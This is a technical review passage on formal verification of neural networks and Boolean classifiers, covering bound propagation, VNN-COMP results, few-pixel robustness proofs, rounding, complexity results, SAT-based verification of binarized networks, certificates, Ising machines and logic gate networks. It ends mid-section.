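Most verifiers try to avoid the cases with bound propagation, which computes limits on each neuron's output, layer by layer. The simplest version uses intervals. In the example, h₁ and h₂ each lie between 0 and 2, so the margin is at least 2.5 − 4 = −1.5. This bound is too loose to prove anything, because h₁ and h₂ can't both be 2 at once. h₁ reaches 2 only when x₂ is 1, and h₂ only when x₂ is −1.

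Linear bounds do better because they keep track of the inputs. For z between −2 and 2, relu(z) never exceeds (z + 2)/2. Applying this to both neurons gives

h₁ + h₂ ≤ (x₁ + x₂ + 2)/2 + (x₁ − x₂ + 2)/2 = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3,

so the margin is at least −0.5. That is closer to the true minimum of 0.5, but still not a proof.

An incomplete verifier would stop here and answer "unknown". A complete one goes on to branch and bound, which splits on one undecided neuron and computes new bounds for each half:

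- If x₁ + x₂ is negative, h₁ is 0 and h₂ is at most 2. The margin is at least 0.5, which proves this half without looking at the second neuron.
- If x₁ + x₂ is positive, the bound is still −0.5. The verifier splits on the second neuron, and both resulting cases have a margin of at least 0.5.

The proof takes three cases instead of four. The reduction is much larger in a bigger network, because a proof that succeeds with 20 neurons still undecided covers about a million combinations at once. In the worst case, the verifier continues until it has fixed the sign of every neuron, leaving only linear programs to solve. This makes the method complete in theory, but it may still return "unknown" if it reaches a time limit.

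In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) observe that the best tools in the yearly competition seem to be converging on this approach, which combines linear bounds with branch and bound and runs on graphics processors. The winner, α,β-CROWN, also adjusts the slopes of its linear bounds to tighten them. The runner-up, NeuralSAT, adds the conflict-driven clause learning that SAT solvers use.

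### Attacks that change only a few pixels

Unlike ε, a flip budget lets the attacker change a few inputs completely while the rest stay fixed. The closest equivalent for ordinary networks is a limit of k pixels, each of which the attacker can set to any value. *FOCUSBRANCH* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) presents a verifier for such attacks.

There are about 2.4 trillion ways to choose five pixels from a 28 × 28 image. If the pixels are black or white, flipping all five produces one new image. Grey pixels can take many shades, so a verifier must check a region of images for each choice of five.

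FocusBranch first uses linear bounds to compute how far each pixel could lower the margin, which avoids checking every choice of pixels one by one. Suppose an image has five pixels and a margin of 8.5, at most two pixels may change, and the pixels can lower the margin by at most 5, 4, 3, 1 and 1. The two largest effects add up to 9, so the margin might become negative.

The program then splits the problem into cases, each requiring a particular pixel to be among those changed. If the third pixel changes, the worst total is 3 + 5 = 8, which is safe. If the fourth or fifth changes, the worst total is 6, which is also safe. Of the ten possible pairs, only the first and second pixels remain. FocusBranch computes new bounds for a remaining case like this and, if they also fail to prove it safe, passes it to an exact solver.

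It can also start with larger groups of pixels. For example, three groups cover all six pairs from pixels 1, 3, 7 and 8: {1, 3, 7}, {1, 3, 8} and {3, 7, 8}. FocusBranch tests a sample of groups to predict which plan will be fastest. Deng and colleagues prove that the method is sound and complete if the exact solver is.

They tested it on 13 image classifiers after a separate search for adversarial inputs. The table covers the correctly classified images that had no known adversarial input within the budget.

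| Pixels changed | Images to verify | Proved robust | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 954 | 952 | 99.8% |
| 4 | 849 | 839 | 98.8% |
| 5 | 740 | 641 | 86.6% |
| 6 | 646 | 367 | 56.8% |

These shares overstate how robust the networks are because they exclude the images on which an attack had already succeeded. In the five-pixel tests, the 11 networks classified 1,058 images correctly. The search found adversarial inputs for 30% of these images, FocusBranch proved 641 (61%) robust, and 9% remained unresolved. The strongest earlier verifier proved 375 robust.

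Deng and colleagues ran their proofs on a server with four H100 graphics processors and allowed up to 30 minutes per image, or an hour for the largest network. That network and the only one for colour photographs were so difficult to verify that the team tested each on only ten images and for three pixels.

### What verifiers achieve in competition

In VNN-COMP, each task consists of a network, a property and a time limit. The organizers run every tool on cloud machines of equal cost and allow at most six hours in total for each benchmark, a set of related tasks. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, a wrong answer loses 150, and "unknown" earns none. If tools give conflicting results, any tool that reports a violation must supply an input that demonstrates it. The best tool on each benchmark receives 100 points and the others a proportional score, so the maximum for the 16 benchmarks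 of the main track is 1,600.

| Tool in 2025 | Score | Tasks solved | Wrong, strict check | Wrong, tolerant check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,566.9 | 2,575 | 0 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,430.2 | 2,437 | 5 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 1,228.4 | 2,092 | 0 | 2 |
| CORA | 987.2 | 1,872 | 2 | 20 |
| NNV | 796.4 | 1,101 | 0 | 19 |
| nnenum | 740.3 | 1,596 | 0 | 0 |
| SobolBox | 593.3 | 1,439 | 55 | 437 |

The scores and solved tasks are from the strict check, which accepts a counterexample only if it violates the property, with no error allowed, when the organizers run the network. The tolerant check allows an error of one millionth. The wrong answers include missing counterexamples.

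α,β-CROWN solved 95% of the roughly 2,700 tasks, but results varied widely between benchmarks. This table gives its results on some of them, including three from a second track for benchmarks with fewer votes from the teams:

| Benchmark | Parameters | Proved | Refuted | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 100% |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 125 | 0 | 62.5% |
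| Binarized traffic-sign networks | 0.9–1.8 million | 0 | 43 | 95.6% |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 | 29 | 64.5% |
| TinyImageNet photographs | 3.6 million | 137 | 38 | 87.5% |
| VGG-16 photographs | 138 million | 17 | 1 | 100% |

The solved share depends heavily on how the proposers chose the tasks. All of the largest network's tasks were solved, but some let only a single pixel change, which probably leaves most neurons decided. For the vision transformers, the proposers removed tasks that a simple bound could prove or a standard attack could refute, so only the harder ones remained. The solved share also counts tasks where the verifier finds a violation, so a high share need not mean that a network is safe. For the traffic-sign networks, α,β-CROWN found violations in 43 of 45 tasks and proved none of the tasks safe.

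Even tools from experienced teams gave some wrong "proved" answers. SoundnessBench, a benchmark designed by the α,β-CROWN team, has a hidden counterexample in each of its 50 tasks. α,β-CROWN found all 50, but NeuralSAT reported 12 of the tasks as proved and CORA reported 18. These false proofs earned points under the strict scoring. Under the tolerant check, the two tools' wrong answers rise by exactly 12 and 18, which suggests that this check counted the false proofs as wrong.

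The CIFAR-100 results contain another contradiction. Under the strict scoring, NNV got credit for 190 proofs and α,β-CROWN for 29 counterexamples on only 200 tasks, so both answers must have earned points on at least 19 tasks. Under the tolerant check, 19 of NNV's proofs count as wrong, and NNV falls from first place on this benchmark to last.

Proof certificates like those in the SAT Competition would prevent such disputes, but Kaulen and colleagues describe requiring them as a longer-term goal.

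The seventh International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) took place in Lisbon in July 2026. *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation* (Wooding, 2026) announced procedures similar to those of previous years. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the same basic arrangement, with standard file formats and cloud machines run by the organizers.

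### How large are the verified networks?

Verified networks are far smaller than many models in use. The largest network in the 2025 verification competition was VGG-16, with 138 million parameters. GPT-3, a 2020 language model, had 175 billion, more than a thousand times as many. The largest network in FocusBranch's tests had 34,688 neurons.

Researchers often shrink a model to make it verifiable. The vision transformer benchmark uses networks cut to two or three layers, which classify only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. An object-detection benchmark replaces the main part of the YOLOv2 network with a much smaller one.

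Another benchmark, safeNLP, concerns chatbots that should recognize when a user asks whether the chatbot is human, or asks for medical advice. A language model turns each sentence into numbers, and the verifier checks a separate network with about 4,000 parameters that takes 30 of these numbers as input. The proof covers regions around the numbers for known sentences, but not the language model that produces the numbers, so a new wording could fall outside every verified region.

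### Rounding can invalidate a proof

Many verifiers assume that a network computes with exact real numbers. Real hardware rounds after each operation, and the order of the operations can change the result. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 rounds back to 100,000,000, so

(100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 = 0,

while

(100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 1.

If a network's margin contained this calculation, a verifier might prove that the result is always 1 even though the device computes 0. Errors in practice are usually much smaller, but an attacker can look for inputs where the margin is also small. *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer, 2026) cites work by Jia and Rinard (2021) showing that this mismatch can invalidate formal guarantees.

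Rounding also caused trouble in VNN-COMP 2025. The organizers found counterexamples that violated a property on one machine but not on another, a problem they had not noticed in earlier years. They therefore published both a strict and a tolerant ranking, and NNV and nnenum swap places between the two.

A verifier can allow for rounding by widening its bounds, and PyRAT's developers say their tool is sound for floating-point arithmetic. The bounds must cover the arithmetic of the device that runs the network. Boolean classifiers avoid this problem because an AND gate has no rounding error and a correctly working circuit returns the same bits on every chip.

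### Does using bits remove the worst case?

In the worst case, Boolean classifiers are just as hard to verify as ordinary neural networks, so replacing real numbers with bits does not by itself make verification easy.

A problem is in the class NP if a program can check a proposed solution quickly, meaning in time that grows at most polynomially with the size of the problem. It is NP-complete if every other problem in NP can also be translated into it quickly. SAT is NP-complete, and no one knows a method that solves every SAT problem quickly.

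For ReLU networks, the problem is to decide whether some permitted input produces a forbidden output. Alsmann and colleagues summarize a 2021 proof by Sälzer and Lange that this is NP-complete. It is in NP because someone can propose a sign for each neuron, which leaves one linear program to solve, as in a single row of the two-neuron table. It is at least as hard as SAT because a ReLU network can imitate a formula. If s of a clause's literals are true, then

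relu(s) − relu(s − 1)

is 0 when s is 0 and 1 otherwise, which is exactly an OR. For an AND of n clauses, relu(s − (n − 1)) is 1 only when all n are true. Additional neurons reject inputs other than 0 and 1.

VNN-COMP 2025 included 100 networks built from random Boolean formulas with up to 100 variables. α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and CORA solved them all, but PyRAT proved only 9 of the 50 unsatisfiable cases within the time limit. Formulas of this size are easy for a modern SAT solver, so translating a Boolean problem into real numbers can make it harder in practice.

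Binarized networks can imitate formulas in the same way. In *Some Complexity Results for Robustness Verification of Binarized Neural Networks*, Goyal and Dutta (2026) write true as +1 and false as −1. A neuron that computes the sign of x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + 2 then outputs −1 only if all three inputs are −1, so it acts as an OR. They use this to prove that finding an input with a given output is NP-complete.

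The same holds for Boolean classifiers with a flip budget. Given any formula over n bits, we can add a bit t and build a classifier that returns 1 exactly when t is 1 and the formula is true. The string of all zeros has class 0 because t is 0. With a budget of n + 1 flips, an attacker starting from that string can reach every other string, so an adversarial input exists exactly when the formula is satisfiable. A verifier that was fast on every Boolean classifier could therefore solve every SAT problem quickly.

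Limiting the attacker can make the problem much easier. If the attacker can flip at most 3 bits, however long the input is, the number of strings to try grows only as the cube of the input length. Goyal and Dutta consider an attacker who covers a rectangle of an image. Verification is NP-complete if each covered pixel can take its own value, but takes polynomial time if they must all have the same shade.

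In the second case, each neuron in the first layer changes sign at most once as the shade varies. With 100 such neurons, signs change at no more than 100 shades, so it is enough to test those shades and one from each of the 101 intervals they separate. A 5 × 5 rectangle fits into a 28 × 28 image in 576 positions, so the total is about 116,000 evaluations.

Quantized networks store numbers with limited precision, such as eight bits, so they fall between networks that use real numbers and networks that use single bits. A 2021 paper by Henzinger and colleagues seemed to show that they are even harder to verify than ReLU networks. It proved that verifying them is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Researchers generally believe that some of these problems are harder than any in NP.

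Alsmann and colleagues argue that readers have misunderstood this result. In their view, the extra difficulty comes from the language that describes the property. Henzinger and colleagues allowed conditions on individual bits, whereas the usual results for ReLU networks allow only linear conditions. Their own theorems show that the number format matters too:

| Network | Linear conditions | Conditions on bits |
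|---|---|---|
| Already quantized | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Exact weights, with the number of bits given separately | NP-complete | PSPACE-hard |

So the richer language raises the difficulty only if the number of bits is also part of the question. The instruction "use 1,000,000 bits" is short, but it makes each input value a million bits long, so an input can be exponentially longer than the description of the problem. This cannot happen with a Boolean classifier, because its circuit has a separate wire for each input bit it reads.

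Quantization therefore doesn't make worst-case verification easier, and in the usual setting it doesn't make it harder either. Alsmann and colleagues conclude from this that a verifier that accounts for a device's actual arithmetic need not scale worse than one that ignores it.

Worst-case results describe how the effort can grow with size. Small Boolean classifiers are easier to verify mainly because they are small, and the same advantage applies to small ReLU networks. The aircraft networks in VNN-COMP have 300 neurons and five inputs, and three tools settled all 186 tasks with a limit of 116 seconds per task. When researchers first tried to verify these networks, some tasks took days and others did not finish.

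Boolean classifiers are also easier to verify because their arithmetic is exact and their wiring is usually sparse. A gate typically reads two bits, while a neuron that reads a 28 × 28 image can depend on all 784 pixels. But sparse wiring does not guarantee a fast proof, since Chen and colleagues' SAT solver failed on sparsely wired XOR chains.

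## How far has exact verification of binarized neural networks got?

A SAT solver can verify a binarized neural network exactly because the network's weights and activations take only two values. In 2018, verification took minutes per image and often failed. In 2020, it took a fraction of a second, but only for networks trained to be easier to verify.

### A neuron is a vote with a threshold

A binarized neuron multiplies each input of +1 or −1 by a weight of +1 or −1, then sums the products and adds a bias. Most networks then apply batch normalization, which shifts and rescales the sum using constants fixed after training. The neuron outputs +1 if the result is at least zero, and −1 otherwise.

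Baluta and colleagues work through a neuron with three weights of +1 and a bias of −2. Its batch normalization adds 0.37, multiplies by 0.8 and adds 2, so the neuron outputs +1 when

0.8 × (x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2 + 0.37) + 2 ≥ 0.

This simplifies to x₁ + x₂ + x₃ ≥ −0.87. Three values of ±1 can only add up to −3, −1, 1 or 3, so at least two of them must be +1. If we write +1 as the bit 1 and −1 as the bit 0, the neuron is the three-bit majority vote:

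y ↔ a + b + c ≥ 2

Every binarized neuron can be written as a cardinality constraint tied to an output bit, where the output y is 1 exactly when at least k of the input literals are true. An input with a weight of −1 is negated, and sparse networks also allow a weight of 0, which removes the input. A negative scaling factor changes "at least" to "at most", but negating the inputs changes it back. For example, "at most one of a, b and c is 1" is the same as "at least two of them are 0". The decimal constants affect only the whole number k.

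The last layer computes a score for each class. Comparing two scores gives another constraint of the same kind, and a robustness query only has to require that some other class scores higher than the original one.

### Why the clauses run into the millions

A sequential counter, like the one that enforced the flip budget earlier, can translate a neuron into clauses. For each literal i and each count j up to k, it needs a variable that means "at least j of the first i literals are true". A neuron with 200 inputs and a threshold of 100 therefore needs about 20,000 variables. Each variable takes four clauses, because the formula must force y to 0 as well as to 1. That makes about 80,000 clauses for one neuron and 8 million for a layer of 100 neurons.

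Narodytska and colleagues generated formulas that averaged 1.4 million variables and 5 million clauses for networks with only 500 hidden neurons. The largest formula had 12 million clauses. Other encodings grow more slowly with the threshold, but they still add many variables that carry no new information about the network.

### Propagating the constraint directly

A solver can avoid this translation by storing each neuron as a single constraint and counting how many of its literals are true and how many are unassigned. Yang and colleagues describe the four cases in which the counts force a value:

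- If at least k literals are true, y must be 1.
- If fewer than k literals are true or unassigned, y must be 0.
- If y is 1 and exactly k literals are true or unassigned, all the unassigned ones must be true.
- If y is 0 and k − 1 literals are true, all the unassigned ones must be false.

For the earlier query about whether one flip can change the class of 111, the constraint y ↔ a + b + c ≥ 2 replaces the twelve clauses for the gates. The query sets y to 0, and the budget clauses require at least one bit in every pair to stay 1.

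Suppose the solver tries a = 1. The number of true literals is now 1, which equals k − 1, so the last rule forces b and c to 0, violating the budget clause b ∨ c. With a = 0, the other two budget clauses force b and c to 1. Two literals are then true, so y must be 1, but the query requires it to be 0. Both values of a fail, so the answer is UNSAT.

The solver still learns ordinary clauses. When a = 1 forces b to 0, it can express the reason as y ∨ ¬a ∨ ¬b, and the reason for c is y ∨ ¬a ∨ ¬c. Resolving both with b ∨ c gives y ∨ ¬a, and since y is 0, the solver learns ¬a, as before. A neuron with 200 inputs and a threshold of 100 has about 9 × 10⁵⁸ possible reasons of this form for y to be 1, but the solver generates only the ones it needs to explain a conflict.

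### The first exact encoding

Narodytska and colleagues published the first exact Boolean encoding of a deep neural network in 2018, using sequential counters and an ordinary SAT solver. They tested it on three sets of handwritten digits. The networks turned each pixel black or white before the first hidden layer and correctly classified 95.7% of the plain digits, 71% of the rotated digits and 70% of the digits on a photographic background.

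For each set, they chose 200 correctly classified images and let every pixel change by up to 1, 3 or 5 grey levels. They compared the SAT solver, an integer programming solver, and a method that divides the network in two, each with a limit of 300 seconds per image.

The third method first looks for a permitted change to the input and computes the first layer's resulting outputs. A second query then checks whether the remaining layers turn those outputs into a wrong class. If they do not, the proof usually depends on only some of the outputs, so the solver can exclude every output pattern that has the same values for those outputs. It repeats the search until it finds an adversarial input or runs out of patterns.

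On the plain digits with a change of one grey level, the SAT solver settled 180 of the 200 images, the divided method 171 and the integer programming solver 130. But "settled" includes images for which the solver found an adversarial input. Narodytska and colleagues report the number of proofs only for the digits with photographic backgrounds. These are the results of the divided method:

| Grey levels | Proved robust | Adversarial input found | Unresolved |
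|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 138 | 53 | 9 |
| 3 | 21 | 98 | 81 |
| 5 | 4 | 112 | 84 |

A change of five grey levels out of 255, which is hard to see, was enough to make the network misclassify more than half of the images. The encoding was exact, but the solver was too slow to resolve most of the remaining images.

### Training networks that are easy to verify

Jia and Rinard (2020) note in *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks* that binarized networks had until then been even harder to verify than real-valued ones. Their solver, MiniSatCS, propagates cardinality constraints directly, and their training method makes these constraints smaller.

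One way to make binarized networks faster to verify is to remove weights evenly across the layers. Earlier methods set small weights to zero, which removed many weights from the large fully connected layers but few from the convolutional layers. A convolutional layer applies the same weights at every position in the image, so each weight it keeps appears in many constraints. Jia and Rinard gave each weight its own trainable on-off switch. In one digit-recognition network, this raised the share of zero weights in the first layer from 16% to 91%, but in the whole network only from 81% to 84%. The average solving time fell from 756 seconds to 0.002 seconds, and accuracy dropped by a quarter of a percentage point.

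The other approach is to penalize high thresholds during training. Three true literals are enough to determine the output of a neuron with a threshold of 3, but if the threshold is 100, the solver may have to assign 100 literals first.

Tests on 40 images suggest that training mattered more than the solver. All rows below are for a larger digit-recognition network trained to resist changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white).

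| Training | Solver | Average solving time | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even sparsity | MiniSatCS | 2,443 seconds | 98.9% |
| Even sparsity and low thresholds | MiniSat, with clauses | 0.24 seconds | 96.3% |
| Even sparsity and low thresholds | MiniSatCS | 0.005 seconds | 96.3% |

The first row understates the difficulty because 65% of the images reached the one-hour limit. With low thresholds, even the ordinary solver MiniSat needed only a quarter of a second, but accuracy fell by 2.6 percentage points.

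### How robust were the verified networks?

Jia and Rinard then verified a small and a large convolutional network on the complete test sets of MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). The MNIST versions have about 4,800 and 48,000 neurons. For comparison, Jia and Rinard quote results by Xiao and colleagues for real-valued networks with the same layout, also trained to be easy to verify.

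Verified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which the verifier proves that no permitted change alters the class. In each pair of figures below, the binarized network comes first and the real-valued one second.

| Images, change per pixel | Network | Test accuracy | Verified accuracy | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | Small | 97.4% / 98.7% | 89.3% / 94.3% | 0.016 / 5.5 |
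| MNIST, 0.1 | Large | 97.5% / 99.0% | 91.7% / 95.6% | 0.11 / 157 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | Small | 94.3% / 97.3% | 66.4% / 80.7% | 0.015 / 7.1 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | Large | 96.4% / 97.5% | 77.6% / 59.6% | 0.12 / 204 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Small | 46.6% / 61.1% | 26.1% / 45.9% | 0.027 / 66 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Large | 47.4% / 61.4% | 30.5% / 41.4% | 0.18 / 366 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Small | 37.8% / 40.5% | 18.9% / 20.3% | 0.033 / 61 |
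| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Large | 35.0% / 42.8% | 22.6% / 19.8% | 0.18 / 422 |

Verification was 338 to 2,441 times faster for the binarized networks, and none of their queries timed out. The times come from separate experiments, but the differences are too large for hardware alone to explain. Building the formula took most of the time for a binarized network, and the solver needed less than a hundredth of a second on average.

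The binarized network had lower verified accuracy than the real-valued network in six of the eight comparisons, by 1.3 to 19.8 percentage points, so Jia and Rinard's description of the two as comparable in most cases is generous. In the other two comparisons, the verifier for the real-valued network ran out of time on 24.1% and 5.4% of the images. If all of those images were robust, the real-valued network would have had the higher verified accuracy in both.

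Some of the robustness on digits comes from rounding the input. The network rounds pixel values to multiples of 0.61, so a black pixel still counts as 0 after a change of 0.3, and an attacker can't affect the black background. The proofs are still valid because the rounding is part of the classifier, but they wouldn't apply to a device that skipped it.

The results also show why a failed attack is weak evidence of robustness. On the small digit network, with changes of up to 0.3, a standard gradient-based attack left 80.7% of the test images correctly classified, but the exact verifier proved only 66.4% robust. For about 14% of the images, adversarial inputs existed but the attack missed them.

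Jia and Rinard also verified a pair of networks that rejects an image unless both agree on its class, so an attacker has to lead both to the same wrong answer. With changes of up to 0.3, this was possible for 17.2% of the digits, compared with 33.6% for the small network alone and 22.4% for the large one. Checking the pair takes only a few extra constraints in the SAT formula. Test accuracy fell to 93.3% because the pair rejects some ordinary images.

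### Certified answers

MiniSatCS produces no proof certificates, because the standard formats have no step for its counting constraints. Yang and colleagues added such a step in 2025. Their solver, CryptoMiniSat-BNN, records the clauses it derives from each neuron, and a separate program checks them by counting.

For example, to check y ∨ ¬a ∨ ¬b for the majority vote, the checker assumes that the clause is false, so y is 0 and a and b are 1. Two literals are then true, so y must be 1, which contradicts the assumption. The clause therefore follows from the neuron. Yang and colleagues proved the checker correct, down to its machine code.

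They tested the solver on the 960 robustness queries that Baluta and colleagues had created for their model counter NPAQ. These concern the small digit networks described earlier, the largest of which has 400 hidden neurons. In 835 of the queries, an adversarial input exists. The other 125 are UNSAT and need a certificate. Each solver and each checker had 500 seconds per query:

| Solver and checker | Solved | Certified |
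|---|---|---|
| CryptoMiniSat-BNN with its own checker | 125 | 124 (99%) |
| CaDiCaL with cake_lpr, using clauses | 77 | 77 (62%) |
| RoundingSat with VeriPB, using weighted sums | 123 | 67 (54%) |

On the queries that both completed, solving and checking with the new solver took a ninth of the time that CaDiCaL and its checker needed. The new solver was only about twice as fast as MiniSatCS. MiniSatCS had already solved all 960 queries, but without certificates, so the main advance was that other people can now check the answers.

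The difference was larger for model counting, which estimates the number of adversarial inputs. A certificate for an approximate count contains the random XOR conditions, the solutions that satisfy them, and a proof that no others do. Checking it still requires assuming that the conditions were chosen at random.

Yang and colleagues certified 827 of the 960 counts (86%), with up to 5,000 seconds for each step. The best earlier certified method, which translates the network into clauses, certified 41 (4%). On the few counts that both certified, the new method was 218 times faster.

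The earlier method counted well, finishing 663 of the counts. It failed at the checking stage because its certificates list every solution in full, including values for the enormous number of extra variables that the translation adds. Storing each neuron as a single constraint avoids these variables and keeps the certificates small.

### An error that testing had missed

Yang and colleagues found that their own solver counted literals incorrectly, which sometimes led it to derive values that did not follow from the network.

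The solver stores every constraint in the form "at least k literals are true", so it has to rewrite the constraint when a neuron's output is 0. For the majority vote, "not at least two of a, b and c" becomes "at least two of ¬a, ¬b and ¬c". Setting a to 1 should then make ¬a false, but the solver had not updated its record of which value counts as true, so it could count ¬a as true.

A wrong count like this can rule out a possible assignment, so the solver could report UNSAT even though an adversarial input exists. Yang and colleagues write that the error was hard to detect through conventional testing. They found it when they ran the benchmark queries through the certification process, and corrected it.

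The certified results cover much smaller networks than the ones Jia and Rinard verified. Yang and colleagues mention large binarized vision and language models as a future goal, but their experiments do not show how much larger certificates would get for such networks.

### Can an Ising machine prove robustness?

An Ising machine is hardware that searches for bit values that minimize a quadratic formula, whose value is called the energy. *Robustness Verification of Binary Neural Networks* (Singh, Saeedi and Zhang, 2026) translates robustness queries into such formulas by adding a penalty for each broken constraint.

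The encoding of a majority vote over three inputs a, b and c adds an extra bit t and requires 2y + t = a + b + c, where y is the output. If two inputs are 1, for example, the sum is 2, so y must be 1 and t must be 0. The output y is the first digit of the sum in two-digit binary. This method only works if the number of inputs is one less than a power of two, such as 3, 63 or 127.

In *Scalable Digital Compute-in-Memory Ising Machines for Robustness Verification of Binary Neural Networks*, Vadlamani, Singh and colleagues (2026) design a memory chip to carry out the search. Lowering the chip's voltage causes random errors in the stored formula, which help the search escape poor solutions. The errors become rarer as the voltage rises again. The final bits encode a set of flips, and running the network normally then shows whether they change the class.

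This method can find adversarial inputs, but it cannot prove robustness. A changed image that the network assigns to a different class proves that the network is not robust, but an adversarial input may still exist when the search finds none. The lowest possible energy would in principle show whether one exists, but the machine cannot confirm that it has reached that minimum. Vadlamani and colleagues therefore claim only to demonstrate non-robustness, although their title refers to verification.

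Their tests are also weak evidence of what the method can do. The networks had at most seven hidden neurons and only had to distinguish the digits 0 and 1. They were 16%, 70% and 56% accurate, while guessing would achieve about 50%. The attacker could flip about a quarter of the input bits, for example 256 of 1,023.

In simulations of the chip, between 53 and 1,510 of the 2,000 runs for each query produced an adversarial input. Simulated annealing, a standard software method for the same kind of search, succeeded more often on four of the six queries.

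Vadlamani and colleagues projected that a chip that does not yet exist at this size would be 178 times as fast and 1,538 times as power-efficient as a desktop processor running simulated annealing. They scaled up measurements from a smaller prototype to get 0.11 seconds and 0.05 watts for the chip, against 20 seconds and 82 watts for the processor. The projection assumes that the chip stores each number in eight bits, but the simulated attacks used higher precision.

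The paper does not compare the chip with a SAT solver. Even if the chip performs as projected, it could only speed up the search for adversarial inputs. A developer would still need an exact solver for every input where that search finds none.

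## Can classifiers built from logic gates be verified completely?

A classifier trained as logic gates needs almost no translation before a SAT solver can check it, because each gate becomes at most four clauses. Solvers have proved claims about all pairs of similar inputs for networks of up to 900 gates. Circuits of that size can do well on tabular data, but they are far too small to recognize photographs.

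### Circuits found by evolution

Iordanou and colleagues treat a data table as a truth table with most of its rows missing. Their *blood* table has 748 records with four features each. At four bits per feature, a circuit reads up to 16 bits, and a 16-bit truth table has 65,536 rows. The records determine at most 748 of these, or about 1%. The circuit still gives an answer for every other row, but there is no data to check those answers against.

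The search starts with a random circuit of 300 gates, each an AND, OR, NAND or NOR. In each generation, the program makes four mutated copies. Every gate and every wire has a 1 in 300 chance of changing, so a typical copy differs in one gate and two wires. The best copy replaces its parent if it is at least as accurate on half of the training records. Accepting ties lets the search drift between equally good circuits instead of getting stuck. Many gates have no path to the output, so they can change without affecting it until a later mutation connects them.

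The other half of the training records is used to choose which circuit to keep. The search stops when accuracy on that half has risen by less than one percentage point in 300 generations, or after 8,000 generations.

Iordanou and colleagues tested the circuits on 33 tables, holding back 20% of each. They compared the circuits with neural networks and XGBoost, a widely used method that combines many decision trees.

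| Model | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|
| Best neural network (nine layers) | 83% |
| XGBoost | 81% |
| Smallest neural network (three layers) | 80% |
| Evolved circuits, up to 300 gates | 78% |
| Best neural network, cut to two bits per number | 78% |
| Smallest neural network, cut to two bits per number | 75% |

The figure for the circuits is the best result across several feature encodings, so it may slightly overstate their performance. Reducing the limit from 300 gates to 50 lowered performance by 14 percentage points, while raising it to 400 improved performance by up to 11 points on four tables where the circuits had done badly.

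The paper describes the circuits as "already verified during the fitness phase" because the search has run each circuit on the training records. Other methods train a model and then translate it into hardware, so engineers have to check the translation. An evolved circuit doesn't need that check, because the search tests the circuit itself. However, the search tests only the rows of the truth table that the training records cover, so this is not formal verification.

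The paper also calls the circuits "robust", meaning that their accuracy varies little when the records are split differently between training and testing. It does not test them on adversarial inputs.

Such a test would often be easy. Running a 300-gate circuit on all 65,536 inputs for the *blood* table takes about 300,000 word operations, or less than a millisecond. Checking every pair of inputs that differ in one bit adds little time.

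After synthesis, two of the 33 circuits had only three gates, not counting the buffers that store their inputs and outputs. Such a circuit reads only a few bits, which makes it trivial to verify but, as shown earlier, limits how robust it can be.

### How training chooses the gates

A logic gate network learns by gradient descent, the method used for neural networks, which makes many small adjustments to numbers. A gate cannot change slightly from AND to OR, so training replaces it with a mixture. Mommen, Keuninckx and colleagues (2026), in *Logic Gate Networks and Lookup Table Networks as Lightweight Hardware Classifiers*, describe the standard method. Each node starts as a weighted average of all 16 functions of two bits, and formulas extend these functions to values between 0 and 1:

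- x AND y becomes xy.
- x OR y becomes x + y − xy.
- x XOR y becomes x + y − 2xy.

For example, a node might be 60% AND, 30% OR and 10% XOR. If its inputs are 0.8 and 0.5, the three functions give 0.4, 0.9 and 0.5, so the node outputs 0.24 + 0.27 + 0.05 = 0.56. Training shifts the percentages towards whichever functions reduce the network's errors. The program connects the gates at random before training, and these connections don't change.

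After training, each node keeps only its most likely function, so the node in the example becomes an AND gate. This can change the node's output. For the bits 1 and 0, the mixture gives 0.4 but the AND gate gives 0. The resulting drop in accuracy is called the discretization gap. A proof must therefore be about the final gates, and developers should measure accuracy on them too, as Kresse and colleagues do.

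### Proofs about all pairs of records

Kresse and colleagues trained networks with three layers of 50, 100, 150, 200, 250 or 300 gates on five data tables:

| Table | Records | Categorical features | Numerical features | Classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 1,000 | 12 | 4 | 2 |
| Adult (income) | 46,033 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Law School | 21,982 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| COMPAS (criminal justice) | 60,798 | 7 | 1 | 3 |
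| Adult, five income brackets | 195,665 | 4 | 3 | 5 |

They trained each size five times with different random seeds, producing 150 networks in total. They used thermometer codes to divide each numerical feature into at most 20 ranges, or five for German Credit.

Their two-copy queries look for a change of class when the confidence on the first record exceeds a threshold. The fairness query changes only a sensitive attribute, while the robustness query lets all numerical features change at once, each by up to ε bits. A record in the Adult table then has up to 26 neighbours for ε = 1 and up to 1,330 for ε = 5.

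The formula has to express confidence, a share of the votes, without division. It sorts the output bits so that position i shows whether at least i of them are 1, then states the threshold as a list of conditions. For example, with a threshold of 0.6, one condition is that if at least five outputs are 1, at least four of them must belong to the same class.

The formula resolves a tie in favour of the class with the higher number, so a proof applies only to a chip that does the same. The version printed in the paper omits the requirement that some class must win. Without it, the solver could satisfy the condition "the classes differ" by leaving both records without a winner, and no threshold that an input can reach could be proved. The program that Kresse and colleagues ran must include the requirement, because it proved such thresholds.

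### Which networks could the solver verify?

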